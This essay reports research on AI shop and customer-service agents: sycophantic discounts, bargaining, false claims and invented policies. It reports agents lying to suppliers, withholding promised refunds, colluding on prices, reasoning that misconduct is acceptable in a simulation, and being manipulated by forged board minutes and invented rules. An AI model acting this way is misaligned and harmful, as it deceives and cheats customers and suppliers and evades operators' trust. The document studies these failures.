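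Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence for memory problems. Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had been filling the context window, which forced the model to condense its history more often and lose details. Training can't explain the improvement, because the model was the same at both settings. Opus 4.8 still earned less than Opus 4.7, though, and its losses to suppliers are weak evidence of how it would treat a customer who wants a discount.

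Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and Andon Labs sees several such attempts on most days at each of its sites. An ordinary shop would get fewer, so the losses at these machines are a poor guide to what it would lose. The two phases are also hard to compare because employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals by the second, which may explain part of the fall in discounts.

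But the customers' mischief explains only why Claudius received so many requests, not why it granted them. The same people ordered sensitive items and asked for instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. It had few defences beyond its training. Developers put a lot of effort into teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, but had much less reason to teach them to refuse a colleague a cheap snack. This difference in how Claudius handled the two kinds of request is the strongest evidence from the shop for the training explanation.

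Claudius didn't always try to please customers, however. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free, and it passed up a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. An agent that cared only about pleasing people would have accepted the offer. Bad commercial judgement explains these cases better than a desire to please. Andon Labs sees bad judgement in the Cybertruck sale too, along with a failure to pursue profit.

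Project Vend can't show how much each cause contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and management between phases. Researchers could better separate the causes by sending identical requests to the same agent with and without cost information, then repeating the test with versions of the model trained differently.

### Sycophancy without a shop

Experiments outside shops remove some of the other possible causes of giving in. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked whether each was genuine. After the model answered, a simulated user said it was wrong and asserted the opposite without giving a reason. The models had no tools to misuse, no costs to look up and no long history to remember.

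One of the six was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the first shop. When the user contradicted it, it changed its answer in 21% of cases and abandoned a correct answer in 14.5% of all cases. When the user asked only whether it was sure, it changed its answer 6% of the time. The other models changed their answers 15.5% to 34% of the time when contradicted and 4% to 11% when asked if they were sure. Every model sometimes changed its answer in response to an unsupported opinion from the user, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so less often than most.

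The test gives no clear evidence that poor reasoning is the cause. The three models designed to reason at length before answering gave up correct answers in 17.3% of cases, compared with 21.5% for the other three, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The amount of harm is less clear, because the paper's numbers aren't fully consistent. On average, models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of cases and from wrong to right in about 6%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. All six models were also older, released in 2024 or the first half of 2025.

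A model can also have a good reason to change its answer. Before anyone contradicted them, the six models were right about 60% of the time on average, barely better than a coin toss. With accuracy that low, it might be reasonable to give weight to another opinion. *BASIL* (2025) raises this objection to much of the research, arguing that a user's message may contain real evidence that makes changing the answer rational. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how much a model's conformity depends on its uncertainty.

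The employee who questioned the staff discount had a sound argument, and Claudius was right to be persuaded. Claudius may also have accepted customers' word on the price of cubes because it didn't know what they were worth, in which case cost information was the right remedy. But a request for a free cube is not evidence that the shop can afford to give one away, so uncertainty is a poor reason to grant it.

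Customers who want a discount usually hint at it and rarely tell the agent that it is wrong about discounts. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), a study of agents doing financial tasks, found that personal preferences the user merely implied swayed the agents much more than open contradiction did. Filtering the input with another language model helped somewhat, but training a model on deliberately difficult examples did not make it robust. If the result carries over to shops, a test in which the customer argues with the agent will miss much of the problem.

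Few studies have looked at what sycophantic agents do rather than what they write. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) points out that earlier tests stop once a model changes its mind, before it makes any resulting tool calls. In its test, an agent completes a piece of work correctly and then receives a message falsely accusing it of a mistake. The test measures the damage if the agent then "fixes" the work. Of these experiments, this is the closest to running a shop, since a refund is also a tool call. But it still involves a false accusation, which Ben never needed to make.

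### When only the bank balance counts

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible effectively countered customers' demands. Anthropic also found that better instructions reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. Training may give a model a tendency to please, but a few sentences from the operator can partly offset it, so training does not fully explain why agents give in to customers.

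Agents can also favor the operator too much. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year, and unhappy simulated customers write in to demand refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 once offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it, according to the business magazine Inc., which also reported that Andon Labs had caught the model lying to customers about refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which tested more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 also refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused most of them.

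These models also began as assistants trained to be helpful, so helpfulness training doesn't by itself make an agent generous. But they are much newer than the models in Project Vend and their training differs in other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain how they behave. Some models behave differently when they think no real people are affected. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation and could use this to justify fixing prices with its competitors.

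Refusing a refund is an error only if the customer was owed the money, and some of these customers may not have been. But an agent that promises a refund and doesn't pay it has done wrong, and it may profit from this in the simulation. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales. If an agent's past treatment of customers doesn't affect sales, withholding a $3.50 refund leaves the agent $3.50 better off, whereas a real shop might lose the customer.

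## Bargaining: conceding too much and pressing too hard

An agent that never hands out favors can still bargain badly. It may aim for a good price but misjudge what an item is worth, reveal the lowest price it would accept, or pass up a good offer. It may also press too hard by lying about prices or keeping money it owes a customer.

### The range in which a deal is possible

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest price a buyer would pay. It depends on each party's alternatives. A shop that can sell its last chair to someone else for $40 has no reason to accept $35.

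A deal is possible if the buyer's reservation price, b, is at least as high as the seller's, s. At any price p between s and b, the seller gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p, compared with no deal. The two gains add up to b − s, which economists call the surplus. Haggling over p decides only how the two sides divide the surplus, but if the talks fail, neither side gets any of it.

Normally neither side knows the other's reservation price, so each guesses it from the other's offers. This gives both a reason to start with an extreme offer. The opening offer can act as an anchor, pulling later offers toward itself. A concession, which is a move from one's own last offer toward the other side's, reveals that the earlier offer wasn't the limit.

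*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example with one AI seller and three AI buyers. A buyer with a budget of $38.37 could afford the list price of $34.99, but it first offered $10.45 to leave itself room to negotiate. The seller told one of the buyers that it couldn't accept less than the list price.

A customer once offered Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Leaving aside delivery and the work of ordering, the shop's reservation price was about $15, and the customer's was at least $100 if the offer was serious. The shop would have gained $85 by accepting without haggling. Even at $40, it would have gained $25 and the customer at least $60. According to Anthropic, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

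The offer may have been a joke, since Anthropic's employees liked to test Claudius, but accepting it would still have been a good bet. The shop would have made $85 if the customer paid, and lost $15 if the customer didn't and it couldn't sell the drinks to anyone else. If the probability of payment is q, the expected gain in dollars is 85q − 15(1 − q), or 100q − 15, which is positive when q is more than 15%. Claudius could also have avoided the risk by asking for the money first.

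Claudius rarely took advantage of customers' willingness to pay. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

### Giving away the limit

A seller that reveals its reservation price gives the buyer no reason to offer more. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in a negotiation where the seller would accept no less than $225,000. People settled at $230,000, the middle of the possible range. Models playing the seller often disclosed their reservation price early, despite instructions not to.

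GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at about $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. That was the seller's limit, so it was the best price a buyer could get and the worst a seller could accept. The paper still faults the model buyers for opening at $225,000, which it takes as a failure to assert value. For a shop, the models' performance as sellers is more worrying.

When conceding, people tended to hold a position for a while and then move sharply, whereas GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer scored almost zero on the paper's index of rigidity. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the prices they got are weak evidence of what a current agent would get. An operator can still check for the same mistake by reading what its agent tells customers about its limits.

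Models can also accept offers too readily without revealing anything. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) tested people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates using probability theory, pushed for as much surplus as possible and often rejected offers. The language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. People made some concessions out of fairness but still bargained harder than the language models. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that other players usually accepted the models' proposals and rejected people's proposals more often.

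Groups of people and groups of models ended up with similar total surplus. That measure could easily mislead an operator because it adds the customer's gain to the shop's. If an agent sells a chair for $5 above the shop's lowest acceptable price when the customer would have paid $50 more, the total is the same as if the agent had charged the extra $50.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment to test how much a better model helps in a market with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which 69 employees of the San Francisco office bought and sold their belongings through AI agents. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterward as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

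Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then traded on Slack, where a program gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language, and the employees couldn't intervene or approve anything.

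Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was all-Opus. Employees didn't find out which one it was until they completed a survey. In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The average employee took part in about five deals.

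The mixed markets show the difference between the models. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per employee | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
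| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals in the four markets and compare prices for the same item. A simpler check used the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. These differences are large relative to the median item price of $12.

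An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent working for the same owner sold it to the same buyer for $38. In the Opus sale, the owner's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the bad tires and latch and offered $55, and they agreed on the midpoint. Before they negotiated, the buyer's agent, which also ran on Opus, had posted an ad saying it could spend up to $100 on the right bike. A careful buyer would have kept that figure private, so the stronger model made the same kind of mistake as the small models in *LLM Rationalis?*.

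A lab-grown ruby also sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $35 when a Haiku agent was. The Opus agent asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down. Part of the difference therefore came from the asking prices.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the like-for-like comparison attributes to the buyer's model, so some of it probably reflects different goods. The like-for-like estimates may also overstate how well Opus agents bargained. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but not the deals, and it points out that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

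#### Instructions to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start with very low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which employees wanted an aggressive approach. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the gain shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The agents didn't simply ignore instructions about style, since one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck and the agent played that character throughout.

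Instructions may still improve an agent's prices. An asking price is an instruction too, and a high one may have worked as an anchor. The aggressive sellers may also have had better things to sell. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

#### Losing without noticing

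The employees with Haiku got worse deals but showed little sign of noticing. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight of those surveyed had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results from all four markets, 17 placed their Opus result above their Haiku result and 11 did the reverse.

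With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey doesn't rule out that people noticed a little. But it does show that a customer or operator shouldn't rely on satisfaction to judge how well an agent bargains. Someone who happily sells a bike for $38 has no reason to wonder whether it could have sold for $65.

An agent can also get a fair price for something its owner doesn't need. One employee's agent bought the same model of snowboard he already had. The price may have been reasonable, but a second snowboard was probably worth much less to him than the first. The agent lacked this information, and he had no chance to provide it before the agent closed the deal.

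Project Deal is limited as evidence about customer service because agents bargained only with other agents. They represented colleagues who had volunteered and were spending money from Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. A shopper who tries to get the better of a company's agent may behave very differently. The experiment applies more directly to customers who send their own agent. If that agent runs on a better model than the shop's, the shop may lose a few dollars on each sale without noticing.

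### When a person does the haggling

Tactics that work against an agent may fail against a person. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $350. The seller, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused and asked for $375. A person would normally raise the offer or at least repeat it, but the buyer lowered it, and the two still reached a deal. A human seller might well have been insulted and stopped talking, yet a test between two agents would count the move as good bargaining.

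People bargaining with a model also try to exploit weaknesses in its reasoning. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), the model made only small concessions to people and mostly gave understandable reasons for its decisions, which is roughly what a shop would want as long as people stuck to offers and counteroffers. But some used what the paper calls reasoning hacks, such as supplying misleading context that the model failed to detect. Others tried to manipulate the model's instructions.

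The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, and a current agent would see through many of these tricks. The study still indicates that a model can hold its price against an ordinary haggler but lose to someone who changes what the model thinks it is bargaining about. A contest over price alone would miss this weakness. The agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 failed in much the same way, although its customer did not need to mislead it.

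### When profit is the only goal

An operator that has lost money to hagglers may tell its agent to pursue profit. The best evidence of what can happen next comes from Vending-Bench 2, where the suppliers, customers and money are all simulated.

Refusing a discount or asking for a low price is ordinary bargaining and harms nobody, even when the agent is stubborn. Andon Labs objects when the agent makes false statements. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

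By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in tests that Andon Labs published in September 2026. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

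These lies work by misrepresenting the buyer's reservation price. A buyer that can get soda elsewhere for $1.00 won't pay a supplier more than that, so a supplier that believes the claim will think the range of prices both sides could accept is much lower than it is. A selling agent could do the same to a customer by inventing another shopper who wants the last chair. The AI seller that said it couldn't accept less than the list price did something close to this. In that game, any price that covers the seller's cost counts as a successful sale, so its statement was false unless its cost was as high as the list price.

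#### Refunds in the simulation

Most of the lies Andon Labs describes are to suppliers, but customers lose out over refunds. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 once decided not to pay a $3.50 refund it had offered, and at the end of the year it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. By the model's own account, this had saved hundreds of dollars. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of requests to refund faulty items and paid none of them. Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

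The profit goal doesn't force an agent to do this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked in the same tests as Opus 4.7, and it still made more money than Opus 4.7 when the two competed. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and has the highest average balance of any model in the September comparison:

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
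|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels when competing |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The table can't show whether dishonesty helps, because the models differ in many other ways. Individual lies clearly helped, at least against simulated suppliers. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought only from one supplier, though it had also been ordering from others.

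Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception in Claude Opus 4.8, apart from price-fixing, but the model accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. This is weak evidence that honesty hurts an agent's results, because Opus 4.8 also fell for fraudulent suppliers and often left its machine mostly empty, and lying less doesn't explain either problem. The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to deceiving suppliers and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

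#### How far the simulation carries over

Models often suspect that the business isn't real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better if it could tell they were real. But an agent in a real shop sees customers only as text, much as it does in the simulation, so it might mistake a real complaint for a fake one.

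Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested and remembered details of Andon Labs' paper about the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's findings. It took customer complaints for test questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was right about both, since refund demands are part of the test and the partners are simulated. Despite its suspicions, it haggled weakly, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

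Belief in a simulation doesn't explain everything Fable 5 did, either. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Yet it fixed prices with competitors, which it had called unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect but engages in kinds that are harder to spot. If that is right, an operator should worry more about unpaid refunds than about blatant theft. A customer promised a $3.50 refund may never check whether the money arrived, and the operator would see only a slightly higher balance.

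There is little evidence from real businesses. The agents in Project Vend had real customers and a profit goal, and their known losses came mostly from generosity. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs now has agents start businesses with real money, but many have had hardly any customers, and so little chance to mistreat them. One business, which prints same-day funeral programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

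## Believing claims that nobody has checked

A customer can get free goods without haggling or pleading if the agent believes a false claim. This happens when the agent acts on a customer's claim about facts, rules or authority that it could have checked, or that it should have known the customer had no power to decide. If a shopper says she paid by credit card, the agent can check the order record. If she says the shop now refunds everything twice, she may be repeating something she read, but only the operator can set that policy.

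An agent that makes this mistake would have refused if it had known the truth, unlike an agent that gives in. The customer may be lying or, like the shopper who forgot she had paid with a gift card, mistaken. The agent should look up the payment method in either case, so it doesn't need to work out whether the customer is honest.

### The newsroom trial

In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Wall Street Journal journalists test Claudius, the agent from Anthropic's office shop. The vending machine was installed in mid-November, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit (Wilkins, *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*). At first a person had to approve its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

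Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and talked it into a two-hour event where everything was free. Claudius largely gave in, although PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that it also came to embrace its supposed "communist roots".

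Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule to demand that Claudius stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. FlowingData quotes an account of the trial in which the rule was about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, which would have had nothing to do with prices even if the rule had been real. Wilkins instead describes it as a rule against charging for goods.

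Seymour Cash, the AI manager, ended the free offer. Long then returned with forged company papers, including board minutes that appeared to suspend the manager's authority and halt sales for profit. The manager resisted for a while, then accepted them, and everything was free again. *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* quotes Joanna Stern, who wrote the Journal's article about the trial, describing the minutes as "very official-looking" and obviously AI-generated.

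The trial lasted three weeks. Claudius bought the PlayStation after all, along with wine and a live fish, and gave them away. Wilkins and PYMNTS report that it ended roughly $1,000 in the red, while the headline of Stern's article gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars".

Claudius probably had no list of the newspaper's rules. But any of the people supervising the business could have told it whether the board existed. It should also have noticed that both claims came from customers who stood to get free goods if it believed them.

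The journalists were trying to make Claudius fail, and nobody published a count of the false claims it rejected. The trial therefore shows that an agent can believe false claims, but not how often it does.

### A false chief executive and an onion contract

A similar mistake happened in Anthropic's offices during the second phase of Project Vend. Claudius was holding a vote to name its new AI manager, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, another employee said that their whole part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same employee then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the people overseeing the project had to give the job back to the AI manager, Seymour Cash.

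Only part of this failure was misplaced trust. Claudius should have counted votes only from the people who cast them, which would have ruled out the claim about the rest of the organization. But it also confused choosing a name for the manager with electing one. Nobody had told it that the vote was to choose a chief executive, and checking the votes would not have corrected that mistake.

The onion contract involved no deception. A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would fix the price in advance for a large purchase of onions in January. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically. It found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle in cash the difference between the market price and the fixed price. If onions cost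 $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe him 15 cents a pound, or $60, and if they cost $0.50, he would owe the shop $60.

Another employee said that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, forbids such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic reads the law as covering this deal, but a private agreement on Slack may fall outside it, because the relevant section of the U.S. Code (2024) bans contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade".

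Everything the engineer said was true, so an agent that checked every claim in his message would still have signed the contract. The agents lacked knowledge of the law, so they needed a legal search or a rule that a person must review unusual contracts. Claudius showed the same kind of ignorance when an employee reported shoplifting. It offered to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

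Seymour Cash seems to have cancelled the onion deal because of what the second employee said, without checking it. That was reasonable, since nobody had bought any onions and the agents could always revive the plan. Agents need to check a claim more carefully when acting on it means handing over money than when it means waiting.

### Why an agent takes a customer's word

The operator's policy, the customer's messages and any documents she uploads all reach the model as text in one context window. Developers label where each piece comes from, usually by putting the operator's instructions in a system message and the customer's words in a user message, and many train their models to give the system message priority. But these labels show only which channel the text came through, not who is typing, what job she has, or whether the minutes she attached came from a real board. In *Agents of Chaos*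 (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks, and one agent accepted a displayed name as proof that it was dealing with its owner.

Models also don't reliably follow the markers they have. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with contradictory instructions. Each of the 12 Qwen models usually followed later instructions over an operator's rule at the start of the system message, while the two OpenAI models usually followed the operator's rule. When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, every model followed the rule more often when it came in a user message labelled as the operator's than when the same text came in the system message. A written label could therefore have more influence than the real channel, which someone could exploit by forging the label. However, the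 conflicts were over small matters, such as how to format a name, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

Agents are more careful when a record contradicts the customer. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things like delete a folder that still had a file in it. When the user didn't mention the contents, the agents went ahead 67% of the time. When the user falsely said the folder was empty, they went ahead only 28% of the time, apparently because the claim gave them something to check. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never acted on such a claim.

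The opposite happened when the claim was about a record the agent hadn't opened. In another set of tasks, the agent had to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and the search displayed one reservation but gave a total of two. Agents cancelled the one they could see 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the user also said there was only one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a claim against the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records. This would fit the newsroom trial, where the invented rule and the board didn't appear in any record Claudius was using.

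### False facts work better than pleading

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested language models that approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. They wrote 130 requests that the rules clearly forbid approving because one required item, such as a receipt, is missing from the company's records. The model received the rules, the records and a note from the customer, labeled as unverified.

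Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised the share of wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. A made-up statement that supplied the missing item raised it by 6 to 22 points in models that answered without first reasoning at length. A model can therefore resist pressure and still accept a false claim, which is a good reason to test for the two failures separately.

The timing of the claim also mattered. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly approved under three conditions: the customer made the false claim in her original request, she made it after a denial, or she made it after a denial but the operator had told the model to treat everything the customer writes as unverified.

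| Model | In the original request | After a denial | After a denial, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.2% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.6% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 36.2% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7% | 95.3% | 40.7% |

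The claim was at least as effective after a reply that promised to consider further information as after a denial, so the denial itself wasn't the cause. The models may see a later message as news that the records don't yet include. Most of them stopped favoring separate messages once the conversation included a line stating that the company had rechecked its records and found them unchanged, which supports this explanation. But that line also made some models less likely to believe claims in the original request, so it didn't work only by correcting the impression that the later message was news.

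Reasoning helped three of the four model families but made the fourth, Seed, worse. With reasoning, Seed approved 42.1% of the forbidden requests when the note included a claim that a supervisor had already agreed, compared with 3.6% without reasoning.

Most of the models in the study were small and cheap. The one frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of the forbidden requests, but it had helped select them, which may have made them easier for it. None of the models could ask for a document or look anything up, though real agents often can.

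### Keeping authority outside the conversation

An operator can make many false claims harmless by using account permissions to control what the agent can do for each customer. The customer logs in before the chat starts, and the scaffold attaches her account number to the session. When the agent makes a tool call, the scaffold checks what that account may do, regardless of what the model or the customer has written. A shopper's account lets her return her own orders but not change the refund policy, which requires an operator's account. If a shopper claims to be the chief executive, the agent may believe her, but a tool call to change the policy will still fail.

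Verifying users' accounts would not have been enough in the newsroom, because setting prices was part of Claudius's own job. The operator would also have had to limit what the agent could do for anyone, such as by setting a minimum price that only an operator's account could remove. Forged minutes could not then have pushed prices below that minimum, however official they looked.

Meta had no such check outside the conversation when hackers used its AI support assistant for Instagram to reset the passwords of other people's accounts. Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached* reports that the breach affected 20,225 people and lasted from April 17 to May 31, 2026, before Meta discovered it. Meta warned users that the intruders might have seen their contact details and dates of birth.

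In a letter to the state of Maine, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta maintained that the AI tool worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code that should have verified the email address. If so, a more suspicious agent might have stopped some of the attacks, but the reliable fix was in the code. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers said their method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. In the same article, security researcher Ian Goldin points out that people can also trick human support staff into giving them access to an account. A check in the software protects the account whether the attacker tricks an AI agent or a person.

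Checks in software also help when nobody lies. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to the simulated shop in τ-bench, with the same name and ZIP code as the customer in the chat. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then changed the tool so that it returned an account only if the customer's street matched as well. This stopped the wrong changes, and agents completed as many tasks as they had with only one customer. But anyone who knows a customer's street could pass this check, so a real shop would still need a login.

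Permissions protect only as well as the operator has set them up, and their names can be misleading. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that two modes of the coding agent OpenCode, Build and Plan, had the same authority despite different permission settings. An operator should test what its agent can actually change.

### A customer whose parcel is missing

Limiting an agent's permissions can't establish whether a customer's claim about a delivery is true. An operator that has lost money to false claims may therefore tell its agent to distrust customers, but this can hurt the honest majority. In the refund study by Yao, Yang and colleagues, the instruction that worked so well against false claims also made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject more customers who were entitled to approval. When company records confirmed that an item was missing, the model without reasoning approved 76.7% of requests with the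 instruction, compared with 86.2% before it was added.

It also mattered where the confirmation appeared. With reasoning, the same model's approvals fell from 97.0% to 75.0% when the confirmation arrived as a chat message, because the model had been told to distrust chat messages. Yao, Yang and colleagues advise companies to verify new evidence and then add it to the records that the model trusts.

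Suppose a customer reports that a $30 parcel never arrived. An agent that refunds every such claim will pay some customers who received their goods, while one that refuses every claim will leave honest customers with neither the parcel nor their money. With good permissions, the agent can confirm that the order is hers and can send the refund only to the card she used, but this doesn't show whether the parcel arrived.

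Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should check a claim against a record if one can settle it, and otherwise ask the user. Here the agent should start with the carrier's tracking data. If the parcel is still on its way, the agent can tell the customer when to expect it. If the carrier has lost it, the agent can refund her without relying on her word.

A customer's claim that a parcel never arrived is hard to check when the carrier has marked it as delivered. The carrier's record is also a claim, and the driver may have left the parcel at the wrong door. The agent can ask the customer to confirm her address and check with her neighbors. If she still doesn't have the parcel, the agent may have no other records to check, and she knows better than anyone else whether it arrived. The operator should decide in advance who bears the loss in such cases.

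A retailer might tell its agent to refund cheap parcels the first time a customer reports a problem. If an investigation costs $6 and always establishes whether the report is true, investigating a $30 parcel saves money only when more than one report in five is false. For a $600 phone, it saves money when more than one in a hundred is false. Investigations also keep honest customers waiting, which is a reason to set both thresholds higher.

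An agent that refunds the $30 under such a rule is not being gullible, even if the customer lied, because the operator has already accepted that risk. But if she also says that an employee promised her another $50 for her trouble, the agent should look for a note of the promise in her account. If there isn't one, it should ask the operator before paying.

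## Inventing facts, policies and promises

When a customer asks about something an agent's records don't cover, such as whether the shop matches a rival's prices, the agent can make up an answer that sounds like company policy. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as if it were true. The customer may bear the loss because she has few ways to check the answer, whereas the operator usually bears it when an agent accepts a customer's false claim.

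Some inventions are errors about the world, such as a wrong phone number or a rule that doesn't exist. Others are false claims about the agent's own actions, such as telling a customer it has emailed her receipt when it hasn't. An agent can also promise something the operator never authorised, such as free repairs for life. The operator can check a rule against its documents and a claimed email against the log of tool calls. No record can show that a promise is true, so the operator has to ask whether the agent had permission to make it. The categories overlap, because a customer who is wrongly told she has 90 days to claim a refund will take that as a promise.

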